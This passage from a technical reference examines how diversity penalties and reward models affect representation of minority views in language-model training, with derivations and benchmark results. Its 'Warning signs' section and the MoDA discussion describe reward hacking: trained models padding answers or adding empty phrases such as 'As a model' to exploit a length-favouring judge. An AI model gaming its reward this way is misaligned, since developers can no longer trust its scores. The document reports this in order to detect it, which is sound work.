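| DARLING, MoDA's prompts | 63.5 | 57.9 | 0.203 |
| DARLING, original recipe | 77.9 | 62.7 | 0.185 |
| DivPO | 80.5 | 66.2 | 0.274 |
| MoDA | 86.7 | 73.2 | 0.482 |

Only MoDA improved on the original model's GSM8K score. But its developers ran the comparison and knew their own method best, so these figures are weaker evidence against DARLING and DivPO than an independent test would be. More than four-fifths of MoDA's gain in average accuracy over the original model came from the tests of truthfulness and common sense, where the original did far worse without thinking than with it. With thinking on, MoDA's average was only one point higher than the original's (76.8 against 75.8), and its GSM8K score was lower (83.9 against 90.3).

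MoDA lost quality on some open-ended tasks too. With thinking on, its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39 while its diversity rose from 0.258 to 0.800. With GLM-4-9B and no thinking, the quality score fell from 4.14 to 2.70. The paper attributes the second loss to a reward model that favours long answers. The trained model had learned to add empty openings such as "As a model". Removing them raised its score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original.

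*Creative Priming*, from a team with a rival method, reports a different result for DARLING on Qwen3-8B with thinking. A judge model scored the trained model's answers 93.6 out of 100 for quality, compared with 90.5 for the original model, but diversity did not improve. The two retests do not directly contradict each other, because one measured accuracy on problems with known answers and the other measured the judged quality of creative answers. They suggest that a strength that works with one set of prompts and one judge may not work with others.

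The same team tested DGRPO, which multiplies quality by average distance. Quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5, and to 77.3 when the team also rewarded distance from the original model's answers. Some of the resulting answers were very short. When asked to name a reputable job, the model once replied "leadership, vision, execution", which the judge scored at 17.

The researchers tried to recover the lost quality by raising the quality term to a power. Exponents of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 gave scores between 76.5 and 80.1, far below the original. This may be because DGRPO converts the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve centred on a threshold of −5. An answer with a score of 0 gets 0.993, and squaring that gives 0.987, so the exponent barely affects answers well above the threshold. Moving the threshold might have helped more, but the researchers did not report trying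 it.

### When the judge scores a view too low

All these safeguards depend on the quality score. Suppose the judge gives the fee argument 0.45 instead of 0.80 because of the position it takes. It fails the gate at 0.5 and gets no credit for diversity, whatever the strength. At strength 2 its reward is 0.45, while the two arguments for closing the centre get 1.10 and 1.05. The group's average is 0.70, so training makes the fee argument less likely.

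Removing the gate does not solve the problem. With multiplication, the fee argument scores 0.135 and loses to the off-topic answer at 0.16. With addition, the fee argument needs a strength above 2.25 to beat answer A, but the off-topic answer overtakes it once the strength passes 0.5, so no strength works. If distance is capped at 0.3, the fee argument wins at any strength above 2.25, but to set that cap the developer has to know roughly how far a real alternative view lies from the usual answer.

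A judge could learn to score a view this way from ordinary preference data. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the standard model of how people choose between two answers:

*probability of preferring the first answer = exp(first reward) ÷ (exp(first reward) + exp(second reward))*

Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer an argument for closing the centre to an equally good argument for the fee because they agree with it. A reward model that fits their choices exactly must score the first argument 2.2 points higher, the natural logarithm of 9. The score is meant to measure quality, but this gap reflects only how many annotators hold each view. In the earlier MoDA example, the original model's five answers had an average score of 5, and the threshold was 4.5. If all five favoured closing the centre, an equally good argument for the fee would score about 2.8 and fall below the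 threshold.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly objects that pairwise comparisons don't record why or how strongly an annotator preferred an answer, and that developers then average conflicting preferences into a single reward model. Rios-Sialer warns more generally that a scoring system can discard useful variation as error when nobody has specified which differences matter.

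Evidence suggests that reward models favour some people's opinions over others'. Elle tested seven open models on 493 questions from US opinion surveys and on a set of conversations involving people from many countries. For each question, Elle used the models to score every possible answer, turned the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The groups ranked in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views fared worse. Prompting the reward models to favour a particular group's preferences did not overcome the bias.

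However, the models agreed best with people from the American South who had less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who gave their political party as "Other" also ranked well, so the favoured groups were not simply the largest or most powerful ones. Elle scored survey options rather than full arguments, so the study doesn't show how much a well-argued minority perspective would lose in score. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may have different biases.

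Choosing a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not reliably solve this problem. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested a broad set of reward models on bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning. Standard benchmark scores were not consistently related to how the models behaved in these areas. Some models avoided certain stereotypes but reinforced others, and an overall bias score could hide the difference. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes bias against African American Language in reward models, so an argument might score lower because of its dialect as well as its position.

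None of these studies compares scores for equally good arguments on the majority and minority sides of a question. Developers can test this by having people who hold each view write or approve arguments for it, then having raters assess how well each one is argued, whether or not they agree with it. If the judge scores the minority arguments lower than the raters do, the developer could set a separate threshold for each view, so that arguments for a view are compared only with each other. This requires reliable labels for which view each argument supports.

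Another option is to train a judge for a particular group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this by discarding comparisons on which the minority group and a general reward model agree. It then gives the remaining pairs less weight, because very large disagreements could make the new judge too one-sided. Reducing their weight might also weaken the views that most need representation.

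### A tuning procedure

The following procedure needs a few dozen contested questions and some people to rate answers.

1. For each question, collect typical answers from the model, good arguments for minority perspectives, and deliberately bad answers that are off topic, padded or in the wrong language.
2. Score all of them with the judge. Set the gate above the bad answers and below the weakest acceptable minority argument. If the two groups overlap, replace the judge or set separate thresholds before going further.
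3. Measure the distances and use the overtaking formula to find the range of strengths in which the minority arguments win. If the range is empty for many questions, change the distance measure or add a cap.
4. Test a strength of zero and several values in that range, each no more than two or three times the last. Keep the prompts, the number of answers and the amount of training the same, and repeat each run with different random seeds.
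5. Evaluate the answers in the form users will receive them. Include some problems with known answers, and use a different judge and encoder from the ones used in training.
6. Decide in advance how much quality loss is acceptable. Choose the setting that gives the most distinct acceptable answers within that limit, and confirm the choice on new questions.

Tuning the penalty's strength takes less compute when selecting from a finished pool of answers than when training, because the developer can try every strength on the same answers without generating more.

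The count in the last step should exclude poor answers. In the *Creative Priming* tests, DGRPO produced an average of 37 distinct answers out of 64 when its reward did not include distance from the original model. Only about 6 remained after low-quality answers and those too close to the original model's were removed.

Developers should also save copies of the model during training, because the last one may not be the best. For DARLING in the same tests, the average number of distinct answers rose to 26.5 after four passes through the data, then fell to 20.5 after ten, close to the original model's 18.1. Larger training groups, with more answers in each, did not reliably help. With the extra reward for distance from the original model, increasing DGRPO's group size from 8 to 32 raised quality from 77.3 to 81.5, but a group size of 64 lowered quality to 69.1.

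### Warning signs

Reward hacking often appears first as longer answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form. Models pad their answers with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30 percent longer than those of models trained partly on rule-based rewards. Those runs did not test a diversity reward, so a developer needs a run with the penalty's strength set to zero to tell whether the penalty or the judge is causing the extra length. A diversity reward can also shorten answers, as DGRPO's three-word answer shows.

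Stray foreign words and symbols are another sign. Li and colleagues' phrase-based reward led a model to switch languages, but the problem can also come from the quality score. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained to write stories using its own judgments of quality inserted stray symbols in the middle of a sentence. It also repeated phrases more often, and its repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Judges can miss repetition, so repeated phrases are worth counting separately.

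A sudden fall in accuracy can come from a change in answer format rather than a lost ability. In *RLAR*, three versions of Qwen3-8B scored zero on GSM8K because they had started writing their final answers in the format of a different math test. Reading a few dozen answers is enough to spot such a change.

One kind of variety can also grow while another shrinks. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B with embedding distance as its only diversity reward. This version's stories differed more in meaning than those of any other version tested, but their scores for variety of tone and style fell substantially.

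A very high diversity score is a reason to check the answers. With thinking switched on, MoDA's answers to the same open-ended prompt had an average distance of 0.909, or a similarity of about 0.09. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, texts on unrelated subjects had a similarity of about 0.11. The encoders may not be comparable, but answers to one question should normally be more alike than unrelated texts. The diversity-only version of MoDA had a distance of 0.993 and could no longer answer most test questions in diverse mode.

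## Working out what the penalty does to a minority perspective

Even with a sound quality score and a well-chosen strength, a penalty pushes a model towards a particular mix of answers, and simple algebra shows which one. The general theorems below come from the works named with them. The calculations on the car question and other invented numbers are this reference's own. They give the mix with the highest possible score, which real training may never reach.

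### Why ordinary training over-weights the majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove what the usual recipe does when raters disagree. Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers an answer, the rest prefer its rival, and the reward model reproduces that split exactly. With a KL term of strength *b*, the best solution is:

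*probability ∝ reference probability × p^(1/b)*

The reference probability is the answer's probability under the starting model. Slocum and colleagues say *b* is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises each answer's share of raters to a power between 10 and 100. If *b* is 0.1 and the reference probabilities are equal, an 80 to 20 split among raters gives the majority's answer a probability of 99.9999 percent. Slocum and colleagues also extend the theorem to several answers. On the car question, where 70 percent would close the centre and 10 percent want the fee, the same assumptions make closing the centre 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, times as likely as the fee.

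Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the KL term, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to the goal of maximising expected reward. The formula is compatible with both explanations. Without a KL term, the highest-scoring answer would get all the probability, even if only 51 percent of raters preferred it, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With a KL term of strength 1 and a starting model that gave the answers equal probability, the trained model would reproduce the raters' split exactly. The usual strength is far too low for that, and starting models seldom give the answers equal probability.

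Tuning the strength of the KL term does not fix the second problem. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that when two answers earn the same reward, training preserves the ratio of their probabilities in the starting model, whatever that strength is. If the starting model favours one by 90 to 10, so does the trained model. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama 2 and found that the starting model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect length is the cause, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another fraction. If so, a long reply that covers every position would start with a much lower probability than a short one-sided reply.

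### Soft Preference Learning

The KL term does two jobs. It rewards entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly over the possible answers, and it penalises cross-entropy, which is high when the answers are unlikely under the starting model. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each job its own weight:

*objective = average reward + a × entropy − b × cross-entropy*

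Ordinary training is the case where *a* equals *b*. Entropy is not a diversity penalty in the strict sense, because it takes no account of what the answers say and treats any two different texts as equally different. This makes it the easiest case to calculate. Slocum and colleagues show that the best solution is:

*probability ∝ exp((reward + b × log reference probability) ÷ a)*

Suppose the starting model gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.9 and the minority's 0.1, the majority's answer earns a reward one point higher, and *b* is 0.5.

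| Entropy weight *a* | Minority answer's probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (ordinary training) | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 25.9% |
| 5 | 39.7% |

Raising *a* clearly helps the minority answer, which approaches 50 percent but never overtakes its rival. But a reward gap of one point means that 26.9 percent of raters prefer the minority answer, by the standard formula for paired choices. At *a* = 1, the value at which Slocum and colleagues say proportional representation returns, the answer still gets less than half of that. Their corollary does carry the qualification that the starting model's own leanings remain. For a true match, the weight has to be:

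*a = 1 + b × ln(ratio of reference probabilities) ÷ reward gap*

In the example, a weight of 2.1 gives proportional answers. The weight would have to be 3.3 if the starting model favoured the majority's answer by 99 to 1, and 1 if it favoured neither answer, so no single weight gives proportional answers to every question.

Dropping the reference term would remove this difficulty. Xiao and colleagues prove that training with an entropy weight of 1 and no pull towards the starting model matches the reward model's preferences exactly, and that only variants with the same best solution also do so. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the resulting text no longer read like human language. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. The damage was much smaller on Llama 2, where perplexity was 7.15 against 5.48.

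The risk arises because the formula has no term for meaning. If an incoherent text had the same reward and reference probability as the minority answer, its probability would also rise from 1.5 to 10.9 percent. A decent reward model scores incoherent texts lower, but there are vastly more of them. Suppose the model can produce one sensible answer or any of a million incoherent texts, each with a combined score (the part of the formula inside the inner brackets) 20 points lower. The incoherent texts together have 0.2 percent of the probability at *a* = 1 and 98 percent at *a* = 2.

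A larger *b* suppresses incoherent text because the starting model gives it low probability, but it also suppresses any view that is unlikely under that model. Xiao and colleagues tested a fix that has the same weakness. It gives the full entropy bonus only to answers whose reference probability passes a threshold, and applies an ordinary KL term to the rest. A minority perspective that the starting model rarely produces would tend to fall below the threshold and miss the bonus. With the best threshold, the mismatch between Llama 2's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

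### What the method achieved in tests

Slocum and colleagues used Soft Preference Learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with *b* at 0.1 and *a* from 0.1 to 1.1, and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared it with a DPO-trained model sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairs of measures. It also beat DPO with top-p, min-p and a similar sampling method on six of the nine. At the highest settings its quality fell too, but most of its answers stayed intelligible.

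It also helped with hard school mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved 58.3 percent of the problems at least once, compared with 48.8 percent for ordinary DPO and 54.1 percent for DPO at a temperature of 1.1. Ordinary DPO did better on problems of medium difficulty.

There is less evidence on viewpoints. Slocum and colleagues had the model write 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz, and had GPT-4o-mini rate each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They measured spread as the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement. Soft Preference Learning with *a* at twice *b* produced more spread than ordinary DPO, and about as much as DPO at a temperature of 1.4. The researchers did not compare the ratings with people's opinions.

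A standard deviation is also a doubtful measure of representation. It is 1.5 when half the responses strongly agree and half strongly disagree, but only 1.1 when the responses are spread evenly over all four ratings. The judge can also rate incoherent text as an opinion. It rated one response from DPO at the higher temperature as strong agreement, although the response had broken down into fragments of code and several languages.

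If *b* was 0.1 here as in the other runs, *a* was 0.2. By the theorem, a view that 20 percent of raters prefer would then get about 0.1 percent of the answers, even from an even-handed starting model. That share is a thousand times larger than under ordinary training but still far below 20 percent. Slocum and colleagues report that the method worked best with *a* between the ordinary setting and 1, partly because some disagreement among raters is noise. So they did not recommend proportional representation in practice, though the theory allows it.

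### Equal distances give equal shares

Penalties that compare answers with each other aim at a different mix. Many of them reward average distance, and the expected distance between two independently drawn answers is:

*average distance = Σᵢ Σⱼ (share of view i × share of view j × distance between them)*

Ecologists use the same formula to measure the variety of species in a habitat. They call it Rao's quadratic entropy, as Eguchi (2024) explains in *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions*. When a classifier simply marks two answers as the same view (distance 0) or different views (distance 1), the formula reduces to:

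*average distance = 1 − Σ (share of each view)²*

On the car question, a model that matched the population's 70-20-10 split would score 0.46. Moving probability from a common view to a rarer one raises the score until the shares are equal, so it peaks at 0.67, when each view gets a third. Public support does not appear in the formula, so a view held by one resident in a thousand would also get a third, as would a view that nobody holds, provided the model can write it and the classifier separates it from the others.

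The result also depends on how finely the classifier divides the views. If it counts closing the centre for cleaner air, for safety and for less noise as three views, each of the five categories gets 20 percent, and closing the centre gets 60 percent in total.

Adding a quality score does not bring the population's shares back. Let the three views have qualities of 0.90 for closing, 0.85 for leaving it open and 0.80 for the fee, and let the model maximise average quality plus strength times average distance. As long as every share is positive, the best mix of *n* views is:

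*share = 1/n + (quality − average quality) ÷ (2 × strength)*

At strength 1, the shares are 36, 33 and 31 percent. At 0.1 they are 58, 33 and 8 percent, and at 0.05 the fee disappears, leaving the other two views with 75 and 25 percent. The quality scores fall in equal steps, so the shares must too, as long as all three views survive. No strength can produce a 70-20-10 split, because its steps are unequal. A developer could produce that split by adjusting the quality scores, but they would need to know the population's shares beforehand.

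### Graded distances can remove the middle view

The fee fares well in that calculation because the classifier treats all differences alike. A graded measure might instead place the views on a line, with leaving the centre open at 0, the fee at 0.5 as a compromise, and closing the centre at 1. If the fee has share *m* and the other two divide the rest equally, then:

*average distance = (1 − m²) ÷ 2*

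The score is largest when *m* is zero, at 0.50 compared with 0.44 for equal thirds. Half the answers then favour closing the centre, half favour leaving it open, and none favour the fee. So one penalty more than triples the fee's 10 percent share and another eliminates it, although they differ only in how they measure distance.

The pressure against the middle view is weak in this version. Giving the fee 10 percent of the answers lowers the score by 0.005, so a small advantage in quality would bring the fee back. The pressure is much stronger with cosine distance. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, and *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) notes that with squared distances Rao's entropy is twice the variance. Using cosine distance therefore rewards answers that lie far from the centre of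 the group.

Suppose the embeddings of the two opposing views are at right angles and the fee's embedding lies halfway between them. An argument for the fee then has an average cosine distance of 0.29 from an even mix of the opposing views, while an argument for either extreme has an average distance of 0.50. At strength 1, the best mix would include the argument for the fee only if its quality were more than 0.41 higher than that of the arguments for the extremes. A balanced reply that discusses both extremes could lose points in the same way.

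Ecologists have long known about such disappearances. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, note that equal shares no longer maximise diversity when some species are more similar to each other than others are. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains why with a forest of one oak species and many pine species. Losing one of the pines can increase diversity because it leaves the oak with a larger share. The book adds that expecting every species to survive assumes that the distinction between species is very valuable. That assumption is reasonable in pluralism, since a resident who wants the fee is not represented by an equal number of arguments for and against cars.

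*A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (2009) shows that every species is guaranteed to survive if the similarity between any two is below 1 ÷ (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of species. If we treat views as species, the limit is 0.5 for three views and 0.11 for ten. Schaeffer and colleagues found median similarities of about 0.70 between answers that expressed different ideas, so embeddings will rarely meet this condition, though views may still survive without it.

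Two changes protect the middle view. Labelling the views and treating every difference as equal brings back the equal thirds. Rewarding the determinant, as DQO does, can also help. Take four answers on the line from 0 to 1, with similarity defined as 1 minus distance:

| Four answers | Average distance between pairs | Determinant, det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| Two leave it open, two close it | 0.67 | 9 |
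| Two leave it open, one fee, one closes it | 0.58 | 10.25 |

Average distance is higher for the set without the fee, but the determinant is higher for the set with it, because a second copy of an extreme lowers the determinant more than the fee's partial similarity to both extremes does.

### A view that never appears cannot earn a reward

These calculations assume that training can adjust the probability of every view. In practice, a program can reward only the answers it has sampled. If 1 percent of a model's answers argue for the fee, the chance that a group of four contains such an answer is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. In the other 96 percent of groups, the penalty has no such answer to reward. A group would need 299 answers to have a 95 percent chance of including one.

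*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can fail completely when a model gives the right answer a low probability. In one experiment, a model had to find a three-colour passcode. It already guessed the correct passcode, green-blue-red, 60 percent of the time, and GRPO raised this to 100 percent within eight updates, using groups of 16 attempts. When the researchers changed the passcode to red-red-green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. There were few possible passcodes, so the obstacle was the low probability the model gave to the right one.

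Larger groups do not help steadily, either. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out the chance that a group changes the model while containing no example of a rare good answer:

*chance = (1 − rare)ᴺ − (good − rare)ᴺ − (1 − good)ᴺ*

Here *N* is the group size, "good" is the probability that an answer passes a pass-or-fail check, and "rare" is the probability of a good answer of the rare kind. With "good" at 80 percent and "rare" at 1 percent, the chance is:

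| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an update that misses the rare answer | 32% | 57% | 77% | 83% | 72% | 8% |

Very small groups do less harm only because their answers often all pass or all fail, in which case GRPO changes nothing. On contested questions, a reward model scores the answers and rarely gives two of them exactly the same score, so nearly every group changes the model.

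A view that is missing from the group can also lose probability, because probabilities must add up to one. If an update adds 0.2 to the logit of a view with a 60 percent share and leaves all other logits unchanged, a view with 1 percent falls to 0.88 percent. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a model with 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size, but with medium-sized groups most of it ended up on a small subset of those answers.

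Their remedy is to shrink the update when most answers in a group are already correct. With groups of eight, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. The remedy slows the loss of rare answers but does not help find new ones. They did not test opinions, and their theory treats each answer separately. In a real model, rewarding one unusual argument might make related arguments more likely, including some that never appeared. A developer who needs a particular view to appear can't rely on this effect, and would do better to prompt for the view or add written examples of it.

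### False balance and deliberate over-representation

The derivations give very different results depending on the definition of pluralism. The table compares four mixes of answers to the car question, with the answers in each mix listed in the order close, leave open and fee. The Jensen–Shannon distance uses base-2 logarithms, so it runs from 0 to 1.

| Mix of answers | Views present | Distance from the population | Chance that five answers all omit the fee |
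|---|---|---|---|
| 100-0-0 (complete collapse) | 1 | 0.41 | 100% |
| 50-50-0 (graded distances) | 2 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 33-33-33 (equal distances) | 3 | 0.33 | 13% |
| 70-20-10 (the population's shares) | 3 | 0 | 59% |

Equal shares suit Overton pluralism best, since they make it likely that a short response set contains every view. By the distributional standard, both penalties improve on complete collapse but stay far from the population. The mix that includes the fee and the mix that omits it are almost equally far from the population, so a developer who tracked only that distance could miss the disappearance of an entire view. For steerable pluralism the target is wrong, because a penalty on shared stance, on its own, favours a set in which only a third of the answers written for a supporter of the fee support it.

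Equal shares can also create false balance, where positions are presented as if they had similar support when they do not. A reader who sees three arguments of equal length for the three car policies could reasonably conclude that residents are evenly divided. The danger is greater on factual questions. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it is conclusively verified or accepted by an overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds, and reasonable if the evidence is inconclusive or a significant part of the population accepts it. A diversity penalty doesn't make this distinction. If 99 percent of a model's answers state a well-established fact and 1 percent deny it, the penalty favours moving towards a 50-50 split, because that maximises the average distance between answers. A quality gate prevents this only if the judge identifies the denial as false.

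In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues suggested stating each position's support as a remedy, though this was still difficult for models at the time. On the car question, a single reply could give all three arguments equal space and mention the 70-20-10 split. But when a penalty spreads the views over separate replies to different users, nobody sees the whole set, so each reply would have to state the split.

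A developer accused of false balance can answer that over-representing small groups is sometimes the intention. Every US state has two senators regardless of population, and someone who asks for policy options wants to hear good ones that few people have thought of. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, which is a reason to show the fee more often than one time in ten. GX-Chen and colleagues explicitly aim for equality with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward of good answers to which the starting model assigns low probability, until all the good answers are equally probable. The method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the answer's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. With the qualities used above,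 the three car policies would get 35, 33 and 31 percent.

This defence holds when a developer has decided which views deserve more space and can explain why. But a diversity penalty alone gives extra space to whatever its distance measure scores as different, whether it is a neglected minority perspective, a third phrasing of the majority view, or a claim that hardly anyone believes because it is false.

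## Testing whether minority perspectives and groups fare better

To find out whether a penalty has helped minority perspectives, a developer has to compare the model's answers with the views of real people. Researchers have built several tests that do this, but all of them varied randomness, the prompt or the model rather than the strength of an explicit diversity penalty, so their results are only indirect evidence about penalties.

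### A test procedure

The same steps work for a penalty applied during generation, selection or training.

1. Name the population whose views count, and any groups within it that need separate results.
2. Ask people from that population for their views in their own words. Split these people at random into a reference half and a held-out half.
3. Generate as many answers as there are people in the held-out half. Do this with the penalty off, with the penalty on, and with the penalty off but a higher temperature. Keep the prompts the same.
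4. Measure coverage, the share of the reference half's views that at least one answer expresses.
5. Measure the share of answers that people in the population would recognise as something one of them might think.
6. Break coverage down by how common each view is.
7. Put the held-out people's answers through the same calculation and use the result as the benchmark.

The first step is to define the population, because a group is a minority only relative to one. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim about pluralism has to state whose preferences define success. A national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets, even if both come from the same survey. In the second step, free-text answers are safer than multiple choice. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes evidence that models' measured opinions can change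 greatly when researchers reword a question or let the model answer in its own words.

An invented example shows why the last two steps matter. Suppose a large survey finds 20 views on a question. Four are common (15 percent of people hold each), six are uncommon (5 percent each), and ten are rare (1 percent each). The developer generates 70 answers under each setting and compares them with the answers of 70 held-out people.

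| Views | Number in survey | Covered, penalty off | Covered, penalty on | Covered by 70 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncommon | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Rare | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 20 | 7 (35%) | 11 (55%) | 15 (75%) |

The penalty raises overall coverage from 35 to 55 percent, but coverage of rare views does not improve. The 55 percent should be read against the benchmark of 70 people drawn at random. They would miss about half of the rare views, so a perfect score was never realistic.

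If coverage were the only measure, a model could score well by producing opinions at random, since enough of them would eventually match every view in the survey. The fifth step guards against this.

### OvertonBench: asking people whether an answer represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,208 people directly whether models' answers represented them. The participants were chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The paper's benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on politics, values and everyday life, and each participant took three of them. For each question, participants wrote a short opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' answers represented their own perspective, and voted on at least ten other participants' opinions.

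A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counts as one view. This avoids the trouble that embeddings have with negation, because participants themselves indicate which statements they agree with. A view counts as represented if its group gives the answer an average rating of at least 4. The score for one question is:

*coverage = number of views represented ÷ number of views found*

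The OvertonScore is the average over all questions. A second version weights each view by the size of its group. For example, the program found six views on gun control. An answer that represents only the call for stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and a mixed position (5 percent) scores 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. A hypothetical model that represented exactly one view per question would have scored 0.17. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as represented if any of the eight models represented it, the score rose to 0.69. Combining different models' answers therefore helps considerably, but still leaves about three in ten views unrepresented.

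Larger groups lost out too. The average weighted score was 0.48, while a model that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek V3 beat that. Group size correlated only weakly with average rating (0.25). Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Even so, an answer that fails a minority may not serve the majority well either.

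The two scores can differ widely on a single question. Asked about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented four of the eight views, but only 7 percent of participants held those views. On universal basic income, one of DeepSeek V3's answers represented one of six views, held by 1.7 percent of participants, which is one person out of about 60. The unweighted score gives this person's rating as much influence as the ratings of the largest group.

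Sixty people are also too few to find rare views reliably. If 1 percent of Americans hold a view, there is a 55 percent chance that none of the 60 hold it. OvertonBench can therefore show whether a penalty helps views with moderate support, but a developer studying a view this rare needs to recruit more people or specifically seek out those who hold it.

The benchmark could also easily miss a small improvement, such as a penalty that raised coverage by 0.02, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the models' scores were 0.06 to 0.08 wide. Scores also depend on the questions used. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the 15 political questions but the lowest weighted score on the other 45, so a penalty tested only on political questions might behave differently on questions about family or religion.

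Political neutrality does not guarantee coverage of different views. On seven models and 15 questions that an earlier study had also used, the answers that people had judged less slanted tended to represent fewer views, with a correlation of −0.41. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but one is plausible because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone's views.

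### Replacing the people with a judge

Few developers can recruit 1,208 people for every penalty strength they want to try, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings for the political questions. They gave it what a participant had written and that participant's ratings of other models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from averaging the participant's other ratings.

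The headline result looks better, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the human ranking of models and the ranking after the judge's predictions replaced one model's human ratings. The other seven models kept their human ratings in each test. If all eight predicted scores are ranked against the eight human scores, the correlation is only about 0.26, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from second-lowest to highest. Some of this disagreement is noise, because the models' scores were close together.

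A developer comparing a model with and without a penalty would rely on predictions for both versions, so the lower figure is more relevant. The judge can help discard settings that are clearly bad, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but people should rate the final candidates.

Changing the judge's instructions changes what the benchmark measures. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same questions and participants, but has the judge decide whether a perspective appears within an answer that covers several. Under the original instructions, the judge decides whether one person would feel represented. A resident who wants the fee might find that view mentioned in half a sentence and still not feel represented, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

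A single coverage figure also does not show which subjects are missing, and *Narrowing the Horizon* criticises existing measures of Overton pluralism for this. A developer who has already matched answers to views can fix this without further measurement by publishing the list of views that no answer expressed.

### PluralEval: comparing answers with a crowd's comments

Researchers can also collect human views from online discussions instead of surveys. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal disputes. Their method, PluralEval, splits each comment into single opinions, groups those that express the same view, and summarizes each group. A language model then judges whether an answer expresses each summarized view. Recall is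 the share of the crowd's views that the answers cover, and precision is the share of the answers' opinions that match the crowd's.

The judge is the weak point here too. Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of its decisions, which matched theirs 80 percent of the time. Most of its errors were accepting opinions that were on the same topic as the crowd's but subtly different. They argue that this does not affect comparisons between models, because the judge is equally lenient with all of them.

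That defence is weaker for a diversity penalty. A penalty can lead a model to produce more opinions that are on topic but differ slightly from one another. This gives a lenient judge more chances to match them to views that nobody has expressed, so the model's coverage score could be higher than it should be. Checking a sample of each version's matches by hand would reveal the problem.

One peer reviewer objected that PluralEval mostly records whether a view is present and ignores how many people hold it. Mundada and colleagues replied that recent research on Overton pluralism usually leaves views unweighted. They had also used votes on Reddit comments to test whether models know which opinions are popular, but votes are a rough guide to prevalence because Reddit's users are disproportionately male and people can vote without saying what they think. Another reviewer pointed out that the main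 test counts views across several answers, while a user normally sees one. Both counts are useful, but a penalty that compares separate answers may improve only the count across answers, not the count within each one.

Models covered fewer of the crowd's views when a prompt stated the user's belief. They also judged popularity less accurately. In one check on the forum about personal disputes, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent when the prompt stated a belief. A penalty that looks effective on neutral questions should therefore also be tested on prompts in which the user has taken a side.

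### What a higher temperature does to coverage

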